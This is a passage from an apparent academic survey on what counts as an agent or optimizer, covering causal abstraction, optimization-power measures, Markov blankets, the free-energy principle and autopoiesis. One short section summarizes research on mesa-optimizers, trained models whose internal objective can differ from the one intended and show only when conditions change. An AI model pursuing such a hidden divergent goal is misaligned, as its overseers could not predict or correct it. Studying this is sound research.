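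The basic requirement is too weak if the modeller allows few interventions. Beckers and Halpern show that if none are allowed, two unrelated models can each count as an abstraction of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) likewise finds that arbitrary translations between variables can pass. Beckers and Halpern therefore add conditions, including that $\tau$ must determine which interventions correspond. Their strong version also requires every intervention in the coarse model to have a counterpart in the fine model, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) includes a similar condition.

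These conditions can rule out a plausible coarse model. Suppose we replace an object's mass, velocity and height with its kinetic and potential energy. This works if we always set all three at once. But if we set only the mass, any pair of energies is still possible in principle, so the change counts as "do nothing" under the definition, even though doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies.

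The coarse graph of the actor-critic system has a similar limitation. It correctly gives the effects of changing the state or the reward, so it can be used to predict what the whole learner will do to the world. But it cannot represent a change to the critic's ratings alone, so it does not show what happens if someone tampers with the critic.

Faithfulness rules out bad frames, but it doesn't select a single good one. The three thermometer graphs are all faithful for interventions on the variables they contain, but they differ in which variables are decisions and utilities. The modeller also chooses which interventions matter. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* allows approximate abstractions and measures their average error, and the modeller can give some interventions more weight than others in that average.

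### Frames, opinions and a privileged frame

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It instead proposes that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rule by which it transforms inputs. A system with memory but a fixed rule doesn't qualify. However, this distinction also depends on how we describe the system. If we count the rule's changing parameters as part of the system's memory, the rule that updates everything is fixed. The paper itself places on/off thermostats in the lowest class, which has no memory, and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in the class above.

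Another problem with the objection is that a claim can be both relative and objective. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Both statements are true, and anyone can calculate one from the other. Similarly, we can calculate how the labels in the thermometer graphs change when we remove the blueprint, whereas no such rule converts one opinion into another. A relative claim can also be false, as the third actor-critic graph is.

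The *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, a defence of biological agency against two critics, compares agency to phase transitions, which are real even though they arise from interactions between molecules. The comparison shows that a property can be real without appearing in the most detailed description, but it doesn't show which coarser description of an organism is right.

Establishing a privileged frame would require a way to rank frames without already assuming where the agents are. The ranking could, for example, reward accurate predictions over a wide range of interventions and penalise complexity. One would then have to show that the same frame ranks first under any reasonable choice of interventions and penalty. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion, but leave the choice open.

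It would also be useful to show the weaker result that every faithful description of a system gives the same verdict over a stated range of interventions. An observer could then use any of those descriptions. The three thermometer graphs come close, because the procedure finds an agent in each, but the agent's goal is not the same in all three.

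## Measuring optimization by the outcomes a system reaches

Measures of optimization score a system only by the outcome it reaches. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes, finds the share at least as good as the one reached, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes gives $-\log_2(2/8)$, or 2 bits, and each additional bit means the share is half as large.

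Simply counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely to begin with. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, therefore give each outcome its default probability, meaning its probability if the system does nothing. The optimization power of an outcome $x$ is then

$$\text{OP}(x)=-\log_2\sum_{y\succeq x}p(y)$$

where $p$ is the default distribution and the sum covers every outcome $y$ that ranks at least as high as $x$. The discussion below their post includes the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would have been tidy with probability 1/2048 without the robot, a tidy room counts as 11 bits.

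### The ranking and the baseline

The same tidy room counts as 0 bits for someone who prefers it untidy, because it is their worst outcome and every outcome is at least as good. If a flatmate would have tidied the room half the time anyway, the robot's tidying counts as only 1 bit.

Counting outcomes without a default distribution can give absurd results. In one commenter's example, the best outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and the others are different ways of breaking them. With a million such ways, a system that does nothing would score about 20 bits. Another commenter compares getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. The desert taco should count for more, but we can't say how much more without first knowing how hard it is to find a taco in each place. This commenter concludes that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem.

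A high score doesn't show that anything was aiming at the outcome. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million scores 23 bits. Even a random choice among eight equally likely outcomes scores 1.1 bits on average, because the score can't fall below zero. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar quantity, functional information, which is higher when fewer of a system's possible configurations perform a function at least as well as the actual one. The paper proposes that functional information increases wherever there is selection for function, and its examples include stars and minerals as well as living things.

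Any sequence of 30 coin tosses is worth 30 bits if the ranking puts that exact sequence first, so Yudkowsky adds two conditions for treating something as a mind with preferences. The observer must show that stating the goal and the system's power shortens the description of what happens, and there must be no better description that leaves out goals. A coin that always lands heads fails the second condition, because "it always lands heads" is enough to describe it. An observer can then use the conditions to decide whether to treat a system as an agent, and the bits to measure how strongly it optimizes. The conditions make the proposal similar to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agent and device descriptions.

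Yudkowsky also regards highly optimized outcomes as strong evidence that an optimizer produced them. A commenter objects that this depends on what optimizers usually achieve. If any optimizer present would have reached at least 100 bits of optimization, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimizer was present, even though an outcome at least that good had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising by default.

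### From rankings to utilities

Optimization power does not measure how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A system that always reaches the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits, while one that reaches the best and the worst with equal probability averages 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is lower, at 2 instead of 3.

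MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried to fix this by measuring utility relative to the worst outcome. But adding a terrible enough outcome, even one with no chance of happening, could then make the score arbitrarily low. Their follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), lists six requirements. The score should vary continuously, not depend on the utility function's scale, not depend on its zero point, be zero when expected utility doesn't change, rise with expected utility, and average over probabilities in the ordinary way. They prove that any measure that meets all six is expected utility on another scale.

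Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which they describe in the same post, drops the last requirement. It measures the smallest shift in the default distribution that would give a result at least as good as the system's. They measure the size of the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum p\log_2(p/p')$, where $p$ is the default distribution and $p'$ the shifted one. The table gives both measures for robots that tidy the room with varying reliability.

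| How often the room ends up tidy | Average optimization power (bits) | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2,048, as by default | 0.005 | 0 |
| Half the time | 5.5 | 0.99 |
| 99% of the time | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| Always | 11 | infinite |

The last figure is infinite because an untidy room has some probability under the default distribution but none with the perfect robot. Measured in the opposite direction, the perfect robot's divergence would be 11 bits.

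It is also unclear whether a measure should reflect how good an outcome is or how hard it is to reach. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* imagines someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery that pays less. If the score must rise with expected utility, the job scores higher, even though the robbery is harder to carry out. One reply is that we may want to count only useful optimization.

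### Small targets and broad basins

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if disturbed along the way. This definition depends on robustness rather than improbability, so the lottery winner doesn't qualify, because a slightly different draw would have produced a different winner. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate does qualify, because it still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running.

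A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way. So is a tree, which tends towards its full size and can grow back after someone cuts off a branch or even the trunk. A satellite is not, because a push moves it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. (Flint later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that cycles within its target set. This doesn't fit his definition, because nearby orbits don't converge.)

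Robustness depends on how many aspects of the system someone can disturb, and how severely, without changing where it ends up. The ball still reaches the bottom if its position or speed changes, but not if it is made into a cube. Adding a robot that moves the ball to the bottom makes the whole system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also adds weaknesses, since changing a single bit in its memory might disable it. Flint describes a continuous range from the ball to the robot but gives no formula for placing systems on it.

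A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target. Changing a few bits could make the robot push the ball to the highest point of the valley, but no such change would make the ball roll there by itself. The tree is in between, because retargeting it would require editing the genes in all its cells at once. Flint suggests that retargetability may point towards something like agency. He counts the tree as an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, and a robot with the goal of moving a ball as both.

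Flint applies his definition to whole systems because many of them don't divide into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. The system of the robot and the ball divides this way, but the tree doesn't, since its DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that a man couldn't earn money without his liver, so one might conclude that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. Flint replies that the man and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026) likewise treats it as a fallacy to ascribe goal-directedness to a part when only the larger whole has it.

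With this answer, we don't have to call the liver an optimizer, but we also can't use the definition to locate an agent. We can say that a house full of builders and materials tends to become a finished house, but not that the builders are the ones who want it finished.

### Bottle caps and backup players

A simple baseline is the world without the system. On this definition, a system optimizes for a goal if and only if removing the system, or randomly scrambling its parts, would leave the goal less well achieved. Filan has disputed both directions of this claim. In 2018 he argued that the condition is not sufficient, because a bottle cap meets it. Water would be more likely to escape without the cap, but the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in.

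In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the condition is not necessary either. He adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility, in which Alice decides to shoot Bob, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to do so if she had decided against it. She seems responsible even though she couldn't have done otherwise. In Filan's version, a good Go player thinks through possible moves and picks those that improve the chances of winning. The player doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them and would take over if they vanished or began to play badly. Suppose the player wins 70% of such games and Shin would win 99%. The player's side would then do better without the player, so the comparison implies that the player is optimizing to lose.

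The bottle cap is a valid counterexample to the bare comparison. If the cap counts as an optimizer, the comparison no longer separates optimizers from tools, the same problem the causal test has with doorstops. Yudkowsky's further conditions exclude the cap because "a rigid lid" is a simpler description than one with goals. They help less with the liver, which has no such simple description. Flint's definition excludes the cap because the water is inside the bottle from the start, and a drop that got out would not return.

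The Frankfurt case is also a valid counterexample to the comparison as stated, though a commenter on Filan's post doubts it. The commenter argues that a player who cared only about their side winning should have let Shin play, so the comparison correctly detects a shortcoming. A player who wanted to win unaided would pass, because nobody else could achieve that. This is a fair reply for players who know about Shin, but Filan's player doesn't. The commenter admits that mistaken beliefs are a problem for this approach. In the commenter's example, a woman who loves paintings presses a button that all her evidence suggests will create paintings, but it destroys them. Someone judging her behaviour by its effects would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

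The Go player improves the chances of winning if we change the baseline to someone who makes random moves and has no backup. But we then have to decide which other parts of the world to remove along with the system, and the original comparison includes no rule for this.

Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the case correctly, at least against a weaker opponent. It does if the question is whether the whole system tends towards a win. But with Shin in the room, the system would tend towards a win even if the player moved at random, so that tendency doesn't show that the player is optimizing.

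### Search, selection and control

Looking inside the system gives the expected answer in both of Filan's cases. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition, because its designer did the searching. The Go player is an optimizer because the player searches for good moves, whoever is standing behind.

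They call a trained model that searches in this way a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses its mesa-objective. An observer might infer a different objective from the model's behaviour. Suppose a model learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. It may be searching for doors or for red things, and its behaviour will look the same either way until it meets a blue door.

Hubinger and colleagues hold that having a goal requires internal search, whereas Flint holds that a tendency to reach a target is enough for optimization. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, AlphaGo's policy network is not an optimizer if it only reacts to the board, however well it plays. Their real concern is the coherent pursuit of an objective, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

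In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) points out that their definition excludes some powerful systems, such as plants. He divides optimization into selection and control. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and keeps a good one, as an algorithm does when it searches for the weights of a neural network. A control process has only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile follows a single path, and each turn affects where it can go next.

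Choosing a baseline is much harder for control than for selection. In selection, the options and the scoring rule are explicit, so anyone can compare the result with a randomly chosen option. For a guided missile, someone has to imagine the paths it didn't take and decide what an unguided missile would have done. The missile's goal may not be explicit either.

Many systems combine control and selection. A chess program controls the course of a game and uses selection to choose each move. Suppose it compares 1,024 plans and picks the one that its model of the game rates highest. This choice counts as 10 bits of optimization within the model, but if the model is wrong, the plan may still lead to the worst possible result in the actual game, which counts as 0 bits.

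Demski doesn't draw a sharp line between controllers and agents. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or means of action, a thermostat corrects deviations, and a plant is like a very complex thermostat. A guided missile may also have a simple model of the world. He considers a chess program clearly agent-like but thinks agency begins somewhere before that point. He doesn't formally define selection or control, and he considers the possibility that they are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

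In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Alex Altair, who has written a series of drafts on optimization, distinguishes it from agency. He treats optimization as moving up a ranking of outcomes, which requires only the ranking. An agent also needs utilities, because it has to choose between uncertain outcomes. If A to E are ordered from worst to best, we can't tell from the ranking alone whether a 70% chance of D and a 30% chance of B is better than a 60% chance of E and a 40% chance of A. Altair therefore doesn't count gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, as an agent, though he accepts that it may be one under the definition of Kenton and colleagues.

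### What the observer's knowledge changes

Yudkowsky describes optimization power as how surprising an outcome would be without an optimizer. Garrett Baker, another commenter, objects that learning how a system works would then seem to make its results less optimized. For example, someone who wrote an optimization algorithm and knew where it would end up could no longer call it an optimization algorithm.

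The tidying robot is a counterexample to this objection. Knowing that the robot will tidy the room doesn't change its score, because the figure of 1/2048 describes the room without the robot. Being more certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy raises the score. According to the reply in the discussion, nobody has to imagine another world, because an experimenter could set up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and record what happens.

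The score still depends on how the experimenter sets the baseline. If the world is deterministic and the experimenter knows exactly what would happen without the robot, the default probability of a tidy room is either 0 or 1, and the robot's score is either infinite or zero. A score such as 11 bits is possible only if the experimenter is uncertain, or considers a range of rooms of which one in 2,048 would end up tidy without help. If the experimenter is uncertain, the score partly reflects their ignorance. If they use a range of rooms, the score is an objective fact about the robot and that range, but it would change if they chose a different range.

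Altair hopes to define optimization without an observer by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of a state. He suggests that a system is objectively undergoing optimization if this length decreases, but he hasn't yet worked out the mathematics. Without a ranking of states, the proposal seems to measure order instead of success. A freezing lake would count as optimizing. A painter filling a blank canvas would count as doing the reverse, because the canvas's state becomes more complex.

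## Markov blankets and the free-energy principle

The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, starts from the boundary between a system and its surroundings, and it doesn't need the ranking of outcomes or the baseline that measures of optimization require. Its defenders argue that anything with the right kind of boundary will look as if it infers the state of its surroundings and acts to preserve itself. If they are right, testing for agency might only require finding such a boundary.

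The boundary is a Markov blanket. If $\mu$ stands for the internal states, $\eta$ for the external states and $b$ for the blanket variables between them, the condition is

$$p(\eta,\mu\mid b)=p(\eta\mid b)\,p(\mu\mid b)$$

An observer who knows the state of a Markov blanket can learn nothing more about the states inside it by looking at the states outside. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, divides the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. Internal states don't directly influence sensory states, and external states don't directly influence active states. In a cell, for example, the sensory states could be those of the membrane and the active states those of the protein filaments beneath it.

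### Heat in a rod

Very ordinary things have Markov blankets. Take a metal rod in a room and divide it into three segments, whose temperatures are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ degrees above room temperature. Each segment loses heat to the room, exchanges heat with the segments it touches, and undergoes small random disturbances. In suitable units,

$$\begin{aligned}\dot x_1&=-2x_1+x_2+\text{noise}\\ \dot x_2&=x_1-3x_2+x_3+\text{noise}\\ \dot x_3&=x_2-2x_3+\text{noise}\end{aligned}$$

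Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, don't discuss rods, but they give a formula that applies to any linear system whose parts influence each other equally in both directions. It yields the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the temperatures vary together in the long run, and its inverse, the precision matrix:

$$\Sigma=\frac18\begin{pmatrix}5&2&1\\2&4&2\\1&2&5\end{pmatrix}\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0\\-1&3&-1\\0&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

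The temperatures of the two ends have a correlation of 1/5, so a warm left end is some evidence of a warm right end. But the corner entries of the precision matrix are zero, which for normally distributed variables means that the ends are independent once the temperature of the middle is known. The middle segment is therefore a Markov blanket. If the middle is 2 degrees above room temperature, each end is on average 1 degree above, whatever the temperature of the other end.

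A rod with four segments, in the order external, sensory, active and internal, has both kinds of blanket state. The internal segment doesn't touch the sensory one, and the external segment doesn't touch the active one.

### From a boundary to beliefs

The argument that such a system appears to make inferences has five steps. Step 4 follows later versions of the principle, which differ from Friston's 2013 paper on this point.

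1. The system has a steady state, which means that the probability of finding it in any given condition has settled down. The surprise of a condition is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the system's usual conditions have low surprise.
2. Random disturbances would gradually scatter the system over more and more conditions. Since this doesn't happen, its average motion must push it back towards the probable ones. The motion can also circulate, and Friston compares it to walking up a winding mountain path.
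3. The blanket prevents internal and active states from responding directly to external ones. Their average motion therefore depends only on the probabilities of the internal and blanket states.
4. For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. An observer can pair them up and interpret the internal state as a belief $q$ about what lies outside.
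5. The variational free energy is the surprise of the blanket state plus the divergence between this belief and the distribution that Bayes' rule would give:

$$F=-\ln p(b)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta\mid b)\big)$$

The divergence is never negative, so the free energy is never less than the surprise. If the belief is correct, the free energy equals the surprise, and motion that reduces one also reduces the other. An observer can then describe the internal states as inferring what is outside the system and the active states as keeping the system in its usual conditions.

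In the three-segment rod, when the middle is 2 degrees above room temperature, the left end is most likely to be 1 degree above. An observer can interpret this most likely temperature as a belief that the right end is about 1 degree above, with a variance of 0.5. If the middle cools, the belief changes with it.

Friston also simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles that interacted at short range. He took the eight most interconnected particles as the internal ones and identified their blanket. The activity of these eight predicted the movements of some of the 82 external particles. For five of them, the prediction was better than any he obtained after reversing the external movements in time. When he stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' chemical states, the cluster broke up. The predictions are weak evidence of inference, since the rod's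 ends also predict each other. The break-up is weak evidence of self-preservation, because anything held together by interactions between its parts falls apart when those interactions are blocked.

### The charge that everything is an agent

Friston acknowledges that the universe probably contains uncountably many Markov blankets and asks whether lifelike behaviour is therefore everywhere. He conjectures that the blankets of living things have especially low entropy because they stay within a small range of states. But a petrified stone also has low entropy, so he adds that organisms move around within that range.

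Later statements are just as broad. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (2018) gives the surface of a cell and a carefully chosen set of nodes on the World Wide Web as examples of blankets. According to *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025), the principle explains why any physical thing we can separate from its environment looks as if it infers that environment's properties.

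A test that looked only for blankets would therefore classify the rod as an agent. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, defend the free-energy principle but call the definition of a blanket "too expansive" to be useful in practice. In a medium where each element affects only its neighbours, even a single element at a single moment has a blanket. They conclude that a blanket shows only that we could divide the system there.

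### Few systems meet the conditions

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that the literature uses two definitions of a Markov blanket, and prove that neither implies the other. The first requires that inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. The second requires that, in the steady state, inside and outside are conditionally independent given the blanket.

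One counterexample has four variables: one external, one sensory, one active and one internal. The external and internal variables don't influence each other directly, yet their entry in the precision matrix is −12/85 instead of zero. They therefore have a correlation of about 0.15 even when the sensory and active variables are known. An earlier sensory state may have affected both variables and then faded, so its effect can't be accounted for by knowing only the present state of the blanket.

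Biehl and colleagues also show that the central lemma of Friston's 2013 paper is wrong if read literally. For some systems, no suitable beliefs exist. Even when they do, Friston's proof shows only that the divergence between the beliefs and the correct distribution doesn't change as the internal and active states change. His conclusion that the divergence is zero doesn't follow, because it could be constant at a value other than zero.

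Later versions avoid this problem by attaching beliefs to the most likely internal state instead of the actual one. Biehl and colleagues consider this a different proposal, which their technical critique doesn't cover, but they question whether the internal states still encode the beliefs. The most likely internal state depends only on the blanket. In the rod, once someone has measured the middle, measuring the left end too doesn't help them predict the right end.

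Aguilera and colleagues studied how often the conditions hold in linear systems with weak coupling. If every coupling is a tenth as strong as each variable's tendency to return to its average, their formula gives an unwanted precision entry of about 0.005, compared with roughly 1 on the diagonal. Approximate blankets are therefore common in such systems, but exact ones require special parameter values. The argument also requires that the circulating motion in step 2 doesn't link the inside, the blanket and the outside. Aguilera and colleagues find that this is true only if the interactions between these three parts are symmetric. Organisms rarely interact with their environment symmetrically. Light, for example, changes the state of an eye much more than the eye changes the light.

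Aguilera and colleagues also object that the free-energy principle describes average motion, not what any particular system does. A system may pass through the same blanket state many times, and its motion from that state may reduce free energy on average, but its actual path depends on its history. They compare the principle to the claim that organisms maximise fitness on average, which isn't enough to predict what an individual will do.

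The charges that the principle covers too much and too little can both be true. Heat flows between neighbouring segments of the rod by the same rule in both directions, so the rod meets the conditions on its boundary exactly. An animal with eyes and muscles generally doesn't. Biehl and colleagues prove that if a system obeys the rule about direct influence and has no circulating motion between the blanket and either side, its sensory states can't directly influence its internal states, and its active states can't directly influence the external ones. The variables then form a chain, like the four segments of the rod, and it is doubtful whether "sensory" and "active" still mean anything. The conditions therefore include rods and exclude most animals when applied strictly, but include both if approximate blankets are enough.

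### Blankets in a model and in the world

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) question whether blankets are physical boundaries. The concept comes from Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic models, where a variable's blanket shows which other variables one can ignore when inferring it. Co-author Baltieri (2021) summarizes the paper as distinguishing these "Pearl blankets" from the seemingly realist use in the free-energy literature, where a blanket marks the actual boundary between an agent and its environment.

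For instance, suppose a modeller replaces the temperature of the rod's middle segment with the reading of an inaccurate thermometer. The ends are still correlated once the reading is known, so the model has no blanket, even though the rod itself has not changed. A realist can reasonably reply that the rod's true middle temperature is still a blanket. For an organism, however, someone would first have to determine which variables are the right ones, as with causal graphs.

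In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the warning but argue that the two uses lie on a continuum. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that the flexible definition obscures the difference between observation and intervention, and concludes that the blanket depends on the observer. *As One and Many* (2025), which applies the principle to groups, also treats the separation a blanket provides as statistical and not necessarily causal. Finding a blanket therefore cannot replace the experiments that Kenton and colleagues require.

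### Histories instead of snapshots

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that some of Aguilera and colleagues' main derivations are largely correct and that the steady-state version of the principle doesn't suit certain simple systems. He denies that this is fatal to the principle and suggests formulating it in terms of paths, the histories of a system's states. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, discuss an ambiguity the critics found in the equations, but argue that the critics misinterpret surprise and free energy.

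*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) develops the path version, in which the blanket is the whole history of the sensory and active states. Given this history, the internal and external histories are independent if neither side directly influences the other and their random disturbances are independent. The four-variable counterexample has a blanket in this sense, because the history includes the earlier sensory states that a snapshot leaves out. The path version also doesn't require a steady state.

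This is a good answer to the complaint that few systems have blankets, but it makes the principle even broader. Anything that interacts with the rest of the world only through its sensory and active states now has a blanket, however asymmetric those interactions are.

### Strange particles

Defenders of the principle have therefore looked for a narrower class of systems. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes mere active inference from adaptive active inference. Two pendulum clocks that synchronise through a shared beam show only the mere kind. Adaptive active inference requires the system to have a model of how its future depends on what it does. This excludes clocks and rods, but the distinction now depends on the model instead of the blanket, and an observer again needs a rule for deciding when a physical system has such a model.

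Friston and colleagues classify "particles", their term for things with blankets, as active or inert depending on whether they have active states. They argue that this distinction rules out panpsychism, because only active particles can show any sign of making inferences. But the distinction doesn't exclude much, since even the four-segment rod has an active segment.

Friston and colleagues associate agency with a narrower class, called strange particles. In a strange particle, random disturbances are negligible and the active states don't directly influence the internal ones. An action can affect the internal states only through its sensory consequences, so an observer can interpret those states as inferring the particle's own actions as well as its surroundings. On this account, a fish that looks to an observer as if it is searching for food believes that it is being carried through the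 water in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth.

The rod isn't strange, because its active segment touches its internal one. A thermostat does seem to qualify if its controller has a continuous internal signal that follows the sensor's reading and noise is negligible, because the heater affects the controller only through the room and the temperature sensor. Friston and colleagues associate strange particles with planning, but they deliberately leave open how far ahead a particle must plan.

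The definition is also hard to apply from outside. Whether a particle is strange depends on what influences its internal states, but Friston and colleagues say that nobody can observe internal dynamics directly because the blanket hides them. Two machines could respond identically to every input even if only one of them had a direct connection from its active states to its internal states.

In one simulation, an eye chooses where to look to tell whether a face is upright, inverted or rotated. Its movements look purposeful, but researchers programmed it to minimise expected free energy. Models like this assume an agent from the start, so they aren't affected by Biehl and colleagues' criticisms, but they also can't show that agency follows from having a Markov blanket.

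### Finding blankets in data

Beck and Ramstead try to find useful blankets automatically. They reject the requirement that a blanket always consist of the same elements, because that rule excludes flames, whose matter is constantly replaced, but allows any piece of an unlit fuse. Friston had said in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a blanket. Beck and Ramstead let blankets move and prefer those that give the simplest description of the whole system.

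Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels each small element at each moment as part of the environment, the boundary or an object. It summarises each group with a few hidden variables, and the environment's variables can't directly affect the object's. An element can't change from object to environment without first being part of the boundary. The algorithm alternates between updating the labels and updating the hidden variables. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the result with the highest estimated lower bound on the probability of the data.

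| System | What the algorithm labelled as an object |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle | Most often, the balls that were moving |
| Burning fuse | The flame, until it went out |
| Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system that switches between two patterns | The moving point while it followed one of the patterns |
| Simulated cell | Five objects, including two stages of the membrane and two of the nucleus |

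The algorithm followed the flame as it moved through the fuse. It labelled the front and back of the burning zone as the boundary and both the burned and unburned fuse as the environment. In some runs it instead labelled the burned part as the object, but those solutions scored lower.

In a second common solution for Newton's cradle, the stationary balls were the boundary, and a moving ball was an object on one side but part of the environment on the other. The Lorenz attractor has only one moving point, so "object" there refers to a phase of its motion. In the cell, the simple and complex membranes counted as separate objects even though one developed into the other. Beck and Ramstead claim no metaphysical significance for these divisions, which may all be useful for prediction but don't reliably correspond to individual things, let alone agents.

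Beck and Ramstead base their approach on maximum caliber, which selects the most random distribution over histories that fits the known constraints, much as MEG does with policies. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) also uses maximum caliber to connect the free-energy principle with integrated information theory, Tononi's theory of consciousness.

Blanket detection could still be a useful first step in a test of agency. If an observer can divide a blanket into sensory and active states, the blanket's statistics determine the system's policy. These states could then serve as the inputs and outputs that Orseau and colleagues take as given, so their test could be run on something like a flame.

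## Self-maintenance and autonomy as conditions of agency

A Markov blanket separates a system from its surroundings, but the system need not have produced it. Some biologists, philosophers and artificial-life researchers think an agent has to produce its own boundary. On their view, an agent is a system that keeps itself in existence, partly by acting on its surroundings.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the central idea in the early 1970s and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components whose interactions keep the network going. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds together the molecules that react. A steel bottle of gas also holds molecules together, but it isn't autopoietic because the gas doesn't repair the bottle.

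The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that autopoiesis only distinguishes survival from disintegration. He argued that an agent also needs adaptivity, the capacity to regulate itself in relation to the limits of its survival. Suppose a bacterium uses two units of energy a minute but gets only one from the sugar around it. With ten units in reserve, it will go on producing itself for ten minutes. An adaptive bacterium responds to the decline before the reserve runs out, for instance by swimming toward more sugar.

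### Three conditions and a bacterium

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient can meet all three.

Individuality requires that the system distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer's help. The bacterium does so by constantly rebuilding its membrane and the reactions inside it. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on without end. This shows that some agents must have boundaries of their own, but not that all must, because a human could draw a robot's boundary and the regress would stop with the human.

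Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be the source of its activity. It isn't enough to ask where the energy comes from, because a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and is still acting. Statistics about whether the system or its surroundings change first don't settle the matter either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require that the system modulate the interaction:

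$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E)\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E)\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

$S$ and $E$ are the states of the system and the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions on their interaction. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third lets the system change some of the conditions, $p$, during a period $T$. The diver changes them by jumping, and then falls under gravity. The bacterium changes how often its flagella, the filaments that propel it, reverse their rotation. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, so this requirement depends on the modeller's frame.

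Normativity requires that a system's interaction with its environment can succeed or fail by a standard set by the system's own organisation. A bacterium meets this condition because it can fail to find the sugar it needs to keep going, while a planet doesn't because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

Barandiaran and colleagues give these verdicts:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
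|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each verdict applies to a system in a particular interaction. Presumably, the person with the tremor is an agent when reaching for a cup, and the kitten is too when it crawls towards its mother.

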